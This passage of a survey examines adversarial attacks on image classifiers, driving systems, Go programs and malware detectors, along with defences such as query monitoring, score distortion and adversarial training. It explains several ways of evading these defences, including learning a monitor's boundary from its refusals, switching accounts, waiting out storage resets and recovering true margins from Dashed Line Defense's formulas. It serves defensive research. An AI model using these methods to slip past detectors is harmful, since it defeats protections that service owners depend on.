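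Real moments are not independent, because one video frame looks much like the next. If the attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, both probabilities would be 90%. The true values probably lie between these extremes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used similar formulas to re-examine the published attacks on six laboratory models. The hiding attacks transferred 39.1% of the time when they averaged success over all distances, but an estimated 12.6% when they required success throughout the approach. For one pair of attacks by the same designers, they estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. They did not test false signs on the commercial vehicles, so the low success rate on those vehicles is little evidence of how dangerous false signs are.

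Memory can't be the whole explanation. All six attacks on the one vehicle model without sign memory failed, and the only vehicle model that any attack fooled had sign memory. The attacks may also have failed because the cars' recognition models differ a lot from the surrogates.

The low test speed may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph the approach would take less than four seconds, and the car would have far fewer chances to recognise the sign and store it in memory.

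### An opponent that wins through play alone

An attacker can also influence a controller by acting in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to play against KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent could only make legal moves. During training and play, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not access the network's parameters. The researchers call this gray-box access.

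Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, further training produced a new opponent that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

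The opponent was not good at Go, since it lost to human amateurs. It won by exploiting a specific weakness that other Go programs shared, so its strategy also beat some programs it had never trained against. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

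- **Practice on known attack positions.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training, and the improved program reliably beat the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent won 91% of games with a different trick, when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Another, using a new form of the ring attack, won 56% of games against a later version that examined 65,536.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. A new opponent still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5% of the computation that the defended program had used.
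- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

More search made the defended programs harder to beat, but it didn't make them safe. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs remain vulnerable because they learn through self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that builds the positions it misjudges.

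## Can a defender recognise an attack from its queries?

Attacks that query the target usually submit many near-copies of one input, which ordinary users rarely do. A defender who keeps past queries may therefore notice an attack before it succeeds, even if no single query looks suspicious. On ImageNet, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures.

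Early forms of query monitoring stopped the standard attacks but failed against an adaptive attack published in 2023. Newer forms examine the relationships among many queries. They have done much better so far, but have been tested against only a few adaptive attacks.

### How query monitoring works

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts these systems share. Each needs a way to reduce a query to a compact fingerprint, a store of past fingerprints, a threshold for deciding when two are too similar, and a response, such as refusing the query or closing the account.

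Blacklight's fingerprints are designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the system follows these steps:

1. Round each of the 3,072 colour values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Put the values in a single line and take every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 runs.
3. Turn each run into a *hash*, a scrambled number that nobody can practically convert back. A secret value goes into the calculation, so outsiders cannot predict the result.
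4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one earlier query. Changing one colour value by enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, this affects fewer than one of the 50 hashes, so the changed image's fingerprint still matches the original's.

### Why the number of accounts matters

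In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed an earlier detector that stores each account's queries separately. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to similar pictures, including rotated or brightened copies. If a new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar queries from the same account, the owner closes the account.

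This makes an attack harder but does not stop it, so the researchers counted the accounts an attacker needed. On CIFAR-10, a targeted Boundary Attack always succeeded eventually, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts. That is one account for every 51 queries, which is as fast as the detector can react, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

Attackers who disguised their queries needed fewer accounts. The most effective variant used a trained network to alter each query so that it looked less like the others. This attack succeeded 76% of the time and used an average of 97 accounts. When the detector compared the pictures' colour values instead of using the similarity network, the same attack needed only 12 accounts.

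Li, Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers can get new accounts easily. Their defence, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those of all users, so switching accounts does not help. It refuses flagged queries without closing the account, which makes a false alarm less harmful to an innocent user.

The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10. The attackers could open as many accounts as they liked and send up to 100,000 queries. ECO is a score-based attack that searches without estimating gradients.

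| Attack | Queries flagged, per-account detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, per-account detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The per-account detector flags few queries because it empties its store after each alarm and then needs another 50 queries before it can raise another. An attacker with enough accounts still gets answers to about 98% of the queries.

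The comparison understates the per-account detector's usefulness because it assumes accounts are free. At $1 per account, the Boundary Attack described above would cost $288 per picture, which might deter many attackers. At one cent per account, it would cost $2.88.

Li, Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who added noise to their queries, shifted, rotated or enlarged the pictures, or took larger steps. Blacklight detected every such attack that found an adversarial example.

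### The 2023 setback

These results were too optimistic. Feng and colleagues introduced an adaptive attack that raised success rates from close to zero to almost 100% on several datasets. It worked against four defences: the per-account detector, Blacklight, a similar image detector called PIHA, and a detector for malware on industrial devices.

The attack exploits the information in refusals. A monitor that refuses some queries and answers others is in effect a second classifier, with a decision boundary between "too similar" and "different enough". Each refusal or closed account is evidence of where that boundary lies.

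Chen, Carlini and Wagner had foreseen this problem for their own detector. They suggested waiting before closing an account, so that the attacker could not tell which query had caused the alarm. But they thought such an attack was unlikely to work, because they expected the attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the detector.

### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

An owner could respond by flagging queries even when they are less alike, but this would also flag more harmless ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analyse this trade-off and, under simplified assumptions, derive an upper limit on the share of attack queries that a monitor can catch. The limit falls as the owner demands fewer false alarms or as the attacker spreads the queries further apart,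 and rises when harmless queries differ more from one another.

Spreading queries out makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, so each step makes less progress. In experiments with Blacklight's and PIHA's fingerprints, Hooda and colleagues found that noisier queries were harder to detect but gave the attacker a worse direction to follow.

In Blacklight's own tests, a stricter setting caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless queries. When attackers had a perturbation budget of 0.15, three times the usual, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary Attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks. Requiring more than 15 matching hashes instead of more than 25 raised these figures to 100% and 70%. It also raised the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless queries flagged, from about zero to 0.74%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would refuse about 7,400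 of them.

### Looking at relations among many queries

Blacklight compares each new query with its closest match and ignores how the rest are related. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPA, which links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two have almost nothing in common. Because an attacker builds each query from previous ones, attack queries form a large connected group, while most harmless queries stay unconnected or form small groups.

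QPA adds up the similarities of all the links in a group. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each after the first with a similarity of 0.3 to its closest predecessor, and a harmless user uploads two nearly identical photographs with a similarity of 0.95. A simple monitor that flags any pair with a similarity above 0.5 would flag the harmless user and miss the attack. QPA can distinguish the two because the attacker's 199 links add up to 59.7, while the harmless user's total is 0.95.

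QPA then passes any group with an unusually high total to a small neural network, which uses the pattern of links to predict whether the group is an attack. It does this only for groups of more than about 15 queries, because smaller groups have too little structure.

The researchers tested QPA on six attacks and four image datasets. They ran each attack with two adaptive strategies. One randomly rotated, shifted and resized the queries, and the other was the 2023 method. They also measured how often each monitor flagged frames from ordinary videos of people's faces.

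| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with altered pictures | 7.79% | 7.72% | 0.29% |
| Attack success with the 2023 method | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |

QPA therefore reduced both successful attacks and false alarms, which changing the threshold alone could not do. Its worst result was on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack combined with the 2023 method succeeded 20% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that some of these attacks succeed within ten queries, before QPA has enough queries to analyse.

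The 2023 method was designed to defeat monitors that compare individual queries, so the 4.08% may underestimate how well an attack designed for QPA could do. The researchers argue that attackers would have to take larger steps to break up the groups, which would make their attacks fail more often.

### Looking at how scores change over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in June 2026, also uses the model's scores, which the owner can see even if the service returns only labels. The method relies on the scores tending to follow a trend during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. For example, the score for "cat" might fall gradually from 0.93 to 0.50 as an attack progresses, whereas in a set of harmless near-copies it might vary between 0.91 and 0.94 in no particular order.

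The method first groups similar queries, using a loose similarity threshold and fingerprints that include secret random rounding. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the method takes the class predicted for the first query and lists that class's score for every query in the group. It then uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether earlier scores in the list help predict later ones. If they do, the method flags the group.

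The researchers tested five attacks: Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Square Attack, SimBA, and a version of HopSkipJump that alters images' frequency patterns to evade Blacklight. Averaged over these attacks, the detection rate was 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Boundary Attack on ImageNet had the weakest results, with a detection rate of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.09.

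On the same ImageNet test, Blacklight with its standard settings had a detection rate of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.42. The researchers attribute most of these false positives to the 2,000 camera stills in the test.

There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Besides testing the altered HopSkipJump, the researchers combined the 2023 method with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump and ran these combinations against the first stage alone. None of these attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries on 20 pictures from each dataset. But their version of the 2023 method may have been weaker than it could have been, because it also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Li, Zhang and colleagues had measured success rates of 98% with Boundary Attack and 82% with HopSkipJump. The researchers also did not test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores.

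### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless sequences of queries and 10 attacks. A detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 6% of the harmless sequences. The share of its alarms that are real is

10 / (10 + 0.06 × 10,000) = 10/610 ≈ 1.6%

The other 600 alarms are false. An owner who closed an account after every alarm would punish 60 innocent users for each attacker.

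This example applies the June 2026 method's figure of 0.06 to whole sequences, although it was measured on individual queries. In a separate test on whole sequences, the method flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 harmless sequences on each dataset. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the example would have 100 false alarms and 10 real ones.

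A much lower false-positive rate makes an alarm much more likely to be real. When Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed attacks with unrelated harmless pictures, QPA wrongly flagged 0.04% of the harmless queries. If the same rate applied to sequences, the service would have about four false alarms and ten real ones.

### Monitoring queries about malware

Similarity between queries is a weaker clue when the attacker is submitting malware. An attacker can add hundreds of harmless features to a program, and a different set for the next query, without changing what the program does. The two versions then look very different, but both must keep the features that make the malware work.

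*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) therefore combines several clues. The system measures how many features differ between a new query and its closest match, and how many features the new query shares with earlier ones. It also checks whether the program has an unusual number or combination of features. A trained model combines the resulting scores to determine whether an attack is in progress. Like Blacklight, MalProtect pools the queries of all users.

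When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns the answer "malware" instead of refusing the query. The attacker learns less from this than from an open refusal, because they may not realise that the answer came from a defence and not the classifier. The disadvantage is that after a false alarm, a developer sees a harmless program labelled as malware.

Rashid and Such report that MalProtect reduced evasion by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware. They also tested an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of the system and found no significant evasion. However, all of these attacks were in feature space and were not tested with working malware.

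### What query monitoring can miss

A pure transfer attack doesn't send the target a series of similar queries, so a monitor that relies only on similarity between queries can't detect it. MalProtect offers some protection because it also checks whether a single query looks unusual. Monitoring also fails if the attacker can run a private copy of the detector, as with some antivirus products, because the defender never receives the queries.

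Attacks that combine queries with surrogates are hard to detect for a similar reason. The successful MCG attacks on ResNet-50 described earlier averaged 4.2 queries, while QPA and the June 2026 method need about 15 before they can assess a group. Blacklight can detect an attack after two queries, but when Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attacks that needed only ten, it detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the attack.

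Ordinary video can cause false alarms because consecutive frames are often near-copies. In the June 2026 sequence test, Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 harmless sequences of camera stills on each dataset, while the new method flagged none. However, a camera's scores could also follow a trend, such as when daylight fades or a person walks towards the lens. A hundred sequences per dataset may include too few such cases to show how often they cause false alarms.

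Storing the queries seems fairly cheap. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes per million queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that keeping 100 hours of encoded queries from a user who constantly sent the maximum number allowed would cost at most $0.14 a month at Google's prices. But they warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Compact fingerprints reduce these risks because the model's owner does not have to keep the original pictures.

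Owners also limit storage by regularly deleting stored queries, which helps attackers who are willing to wait. QPA clears its records every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who worked around these resets would need an average of 333 days to alter one picture, but that average includes attacks that take tens of thousands of queries. SurFree, one of the faster label-only attacks they tested, needed an average of 191 queries on pictures of celebrities' faces, and QPA usually detected it after about 18. By the same calculation, SurFree would take only about 11 days.

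## Can a defender hide or distort what the model reveals?

A model's owner can change the answer to every query, whereas query monitoring leaves answers unchanged until it detects an attack. The owner can return fewer scores, round them, add random noise, or distort the scores without changing the label. These defenses don't require retraining the model, and some make score-based attacks fail much more often. They are far less effective against attacks that need only labels or don't use the model's answers at all.

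### Returning fewer scores

The simplest option is to return only the label and withhold the confidence scores. Honest users then lose their best clue to when the model might be wrong. That matters to a doctor reading a scan, but hardly to the users of a mail filter that only delivers or blocks messages.

The protection depends on how far the attacker may change the input. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared the score-based Square Attack with a label-only attack, RamBoAttack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier that normally gets 94.8% of pictures right, allowing each attack 2,500 queries per picture.

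| Euclidean budget | Accuracy under Square Attack | Accuracy under RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 94.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 69.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 10.4% |

Hiding the scores looks like a nearly complete defence at a budget of 1.5 but achieves little at 2.5. ADBA's results also show that RamBoAttack is a poor measure of what label-only attackers can do now, although hiding scores still helps more against targeted attacks.

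### Rounding the scores

Rounding a model's scores hides small changes in them. Suppose a filter rounds its scores to one decimal place and a blocked picture scores 0.93. The filter reports 0.9 until the true score falls below 0.85, so an attacker who makes tiny test changes to the picture sees no slope.

An attacker can get around rounding by testing larger changes. Each point where the rounded score switches also acts like a decision boundary, so the attacker can use label-only methods to push the picture's score from 0.9 to 0.8, then 0.7, and so on. These intermediate goals make the task easier than with only a label. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, report that rounding performs poorly as a defence. Honest users lose little if the owner keeps two decimal places, but coarser rounding brings the service closer to returning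 only a label.

### Adding noise to the input

The owner can also add random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse how this disturbs an attacker's estimate of the gradient. If the attacker tests a step of size μ in direction u, and the owner adds noise of size ν, the measured slope becomes

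[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ

Here v₁ and v₂ are fresh random noise for each query. The defence works well only if ν is large compared with μ.

The earlier two-input model, whose margin is 2x − y, shows why. A step of 0.1 in both inputs raises the margin by 0.1. If the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, the difference between the margins from two queries has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the attacker gets the direction of the change wrong about 38% of the time. With a step of 1, the error rate falls below 0.1%.

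Real models are not linear, so large steps make attacks fail more often. Qin and colleagues found that raising the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of the NES attack on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The owner cannot keep adding noise either, because it also makes the model misclassify ordinary inputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured how noise affected both attack success and ordinary accuracy on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without a defence, Square Attack with a max-norm budget of 0.05 always succeeded within 10,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced the attack's success rate to 89.8% and the model's ordinary accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Noise of 0.02 reduced the success rate to 79.0% and ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points.

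Attackers can also submit the same input several times and average the answers. In another test, Dashtbani and colleagues limited Square Attack to 1,000 steps. With noise of 0.01, the attack succeeded 56.8% of the time using one query per step and 82.7% using ten. The defence therefore did more to raise the number of queries needed than to prevent attacks.

Unlike the defences below, input noise can change labels, so it also disturbs label-only attacks near the decision boundary. *Randomised smoothing* also adds noise, but it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which makes the label more stable.

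### Adding randomness to the scores

A defender can instead add noise to the model's output. Aithal and Li calculated that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 could force an attacker to make as many as 10¹⁵ queries. But their ImageNet calculation assumed that the attacker tests changes so small that they move the score by about 0.00000005 on average, which even slight noise would hide. Square Attack, which makes much larger changes, still succeeded 87.8% of the time when Dashtbani and colleagues tested a later version of this defense on an ImageNet classifier, and the model's accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

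Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, never changes the label. It multiplies all the *logits*, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, by a random positive number m. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power m. If the original probabilities are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4, then m = 2 gives a ratio of 16 and a top score of 94%, while m = 0.5 gives a ratio of 2 and a top score of 67%.

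When m was drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack succeeded 48.5% of the time on the same ImageNet classifier. Averaging helped the attacker less than it did against input noise. In the 1,000-step test on CIFAR-10, averaging ten queries per step raised success only from 36.3% to 42.5%.

An attacker who sees every score might do better without averaging. If the logits are 6, 4 and 2, the gap between the first and second is half the gap between the first and third, whatever the value of m. An attack could try to reduce this ratio to zero. It would need precise scores, though, and a large m can push the probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the attacker can no longer recover the ratio.

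### AAA: a margin that runs backwards

Chen and colleagues proposed deliberately misleading the attacker. Their defence, called AAA after the paper's title, alters the margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. A margin of 5 means that the top class is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the runner-up. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals and, within each one, makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls.

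In the linear version, the displayed margin is

c − α(L − c), where c = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½) · τ

Here L is the true margin, τ is the length of an interval, c is the midpoint of the interval that contains L, and α sets the strength of the reversal. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With τ = 8 and α = 1, the midpoint of the lowest interval is 4, and the displayed margins are:

| True margin | Displayed margin |
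|---|---|
| 9 | 15 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |

When the true margin is 5, the attacker sees 3. If a change lowers the true margin to 3, the attacker sees 5 and rejects the change. Lowering the true margin from 9 to 7 looks like a huge success, but every later improvement looks like a setback unless a single step takes the margin below zero.

AAA also adjusts the scores so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, so honest users may get slightly better confidence scores. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0.1%, but with AAA it stayed at 80.6%.

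An attacker's obvious response is to look for changes that raise the displayed margin. In a test with 100 queries, this reversed search cut accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a version called AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in a smooth wave. The reversed search cut its accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.4%. They also argued that real attackers would struggle to work out which defence they were facing.

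Two teams showed in 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to work out how the defense distorts the displayed margin. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) had Square Attack lower the displayed margin until the attack made no progress for 23 steps, then raise the margin until the attack stalled again, and keep alternating. On one ImageNet network, this cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. The tactic works because, at any given point, a smooth wave can mislead a search for lower values or a search for higher ones, but not both.

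Dashtbani and colleagues tested almost the same tactic on CIFAR-10, where it raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115, so AAA-sine still slowed the attacker.

### Dashed Line Defense: an ambiguous margin

Fu and colleagues tried to mislead searches in both directions. Their defence also divides the margins into intervals of length τ, but it has two formulas for the displayed margin:

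upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower value = b + hτ − h(L − b)

Here b is the start of the interval and h is a number between 0 and 1. The upper value falls as the true margin falls, while the lower value rises. The defence switches between them in narrow bands, so a plot of the displayed margin looks like two dashed lines. With the settings used in the main experiments, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, some examples are:

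| True margin | Formula | Displayed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Upper | 3.90 |
| 2.9 | Upper | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | Lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | Upper | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | Lower | 1.02 |

An ordinary attacker who reaches 2.8 will reject 2.7 and 2.6, because their displayed margins are higher. An attacker who searches for higher values gets stuck in a similar way on the upper line.

Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly without an attack. Each version could change a picture by at most 0.05 under the max norm and make up to 2,500 queries per picture. One was the ordinary version, one switched direction, and two sometimes accepted changes that looked worse to escape traps. The table gives accuracy under the ordinary attack, then under the most damaging of the four.

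| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6%, 1.6% | 3.1%, 3.1% | 15.1%, 15.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.3%, 53.1% | 53.8%, 53.8% | 73.0%, 73.0% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4%, 22.2% | 79.9%, 17.5% | 91.9%, 40.6% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4%, 36.8% | 61.7%, 41.5% | 70.5%, 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3%, 60.9% | 76.4%, 66.3% | 91.0%, 81.4% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result on every network, but the attack that did the most damage to it was weak. That attack, based on simulated annealing, left even an undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the defence would fare against a strong attack designed for it.

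The formulas suggest one such attack. In each interval, the lower values never exceed b + hτ and the upper values never fall below it. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula produced a displayed margin and calculate the true margin. With the settings above, a displayed margin of 0.96 is below 1.8, so it must be a lower value, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8. None of the four attacks used this method. The owner could keep τ and h secret, but a determined attacker might estimate them from the scores.

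There is also a mathematical guarantee, for a version that picks the upper value at random with probability p. If no single step changes the true margin by as much as e, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and e = 1, that is about 3%, but with e = 3 it is 50%. The guarantee also requires an initial margin of at least τ. With τ = 6, the top class must start out at least 403 times as probable as the runner-up, so pictures the model is less sure of have no guarantee. The random version has a weakness of its own, because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the fixed bands.

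Honest users keep the correct label but can get very misleading confidence scores. In a two-class model with these settings, a true margin of 5.85 appears as 5.90 (99.7% confidence), while a true margin of 5.90 appears as 0.03 (51%). Two nearly identical pictures could therefore get very different scores, and a system that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would send them many cases that the model had classified with high confidence. A smaller τ reduces the distortion but weakens the defence.

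### Gradient confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense need only the model's scores, but the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's parameters. For each query, it calculates the true gradient of the margin. It then searches for scores that keep the same top label and stay close to the originals, but would make the attacker infer a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 class scores before rescaling them to add up to 1. The defence increases the time per query by about 15%.

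The table shows how often attacks succeeded with a max-norm budget of 0.05. The ordinary attack had 1,000 queries per picture. The ImageNet columns are for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Defence | Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | Averaging ten answers, ImageNet | Switching direction, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 47.3% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 24.0% | 30.1% |

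Javeri and colleagues conclude that gradient confusion is the most robust of the three defences, because the two adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 30.1% of the time. But ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same transformer, so the lead over Random Logit Scaling, whose figure is 36.2%, is small. Neither adaptive attack was well suited to gradient confusion, and averaging can't help when repeated queries return the same scores.

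The gradient that the attacker infers is also closer to the true one than the name suggests. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, it was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. At 28 degrees, the attacker misjudges about 16% of small random steps. That slows an attack, but most of the information is still correct, so an attacker with more than 1,000 queries might do considerably better.

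Gradient confusion distorted the scores more than any other defence in the comparison. On ImageNet, the changes to a picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. A total of 0.58 is equivalent to reporting 90% confidence as 61% and giving the other 29 points to other classes. This exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the scores after applying the limit.

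### The decision boundary has not moved

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion all preserve the model's label, so they reduce accuracy little or not at all. For the same reason, they don't remove any adversarial examples, and an attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack as if there were no defence. Chen and colleagues exclude label-only attacks from AAA's scope as too inefficient to matter in practice, but they have since become much faster.

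ADBA, which uses only labels, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about half of the ImageNet pictures within 273 queries, with the same budget of 0.05. Against a ResNet-50 defended by gradient confusion, two score-based attacks, Bandit and SignHunter, succeeded only 35.7% and 20.2% of the time within 1,000 queries. The attacker would have done better to use labels alone. If the attacker can choose the method, then, distorting the scores can't protect a model better than withholding them. Distorted scores still give honest users some indication of confidence, but this is useful only if the distortion is small.

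Pure transfer attacks avoid these defences too, because they never use the target's scores. Training a surrogate on the target's answers is harder when those answers are false, but it can still work. QueryNet, which trains surrogates this way, cut the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 49.6% with linear AAA in place, whereas Square Attack left it at 80.6%.

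## Can the model itself be made hard to fool?

The owner can retrain the model so that fewer adversarial examples exist, instead of distorting the scores. This helps regardless of what the attacker knows, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it protects only against the kinds of change the owner planned for.

### Training on the worst case

In *adversarial training*, the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

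min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, and θ and J are again the model's parameters and loss. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. In practice, the owner alters each batch of pictures with projected gradient descent, updates the model using the altered pictures, and then attacks the updated model with the next batch.

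Scores, labels and surrogates only help an attacker search for an adversarial example, so every search fails if none exists within the allowed amount of change. In practice, adversarial training does not guarantee this, because projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum loss and the model never learns to classify every altered picture correctly. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept reaching similar loss values. This suggests, but does not prove, that the attack rarely misses a change that would raise the loss much further.

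On CIFAR-10, their robust network had 87.3% accuracy without an attack and 45.8% under a white-box attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Transfer attacks did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% when the surrogate was a separately trained copy of the same robust network. When the surrogate was a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, accuracy was 86.0%, only 1.3 points below the network's accuracy without an attack.

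### What it costs

The same network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, about eight percentage points higher than with adversarial training. To see why accuracy can fall, suppose a model can recognise animals either by their outlines, which give the right answer 90% of the time, or by thousands of faint textures, which together give it 99% of the time. If the attacker can reverse every texture within the budget, adversarial training makes the model rely more on outlines, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls towards 90%.

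*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each max-norm test under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
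| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack fools these models on about a fifth of the pictures they would otherwise get right. The last column overstates the loss from adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have different designs. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

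Adversarial training also takes much more computing than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per picture on CIFAR-10, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human robustness with the methods of the time would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. This estimate extrapolates very far from 238 training runs, but it suggests that progress depends on better methods.

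A model trained to resist input changes under one measure of size may be weak under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from the max-norm ranking with several other measures and reports failures that the usual test missed.

### Learning from attacks on other models

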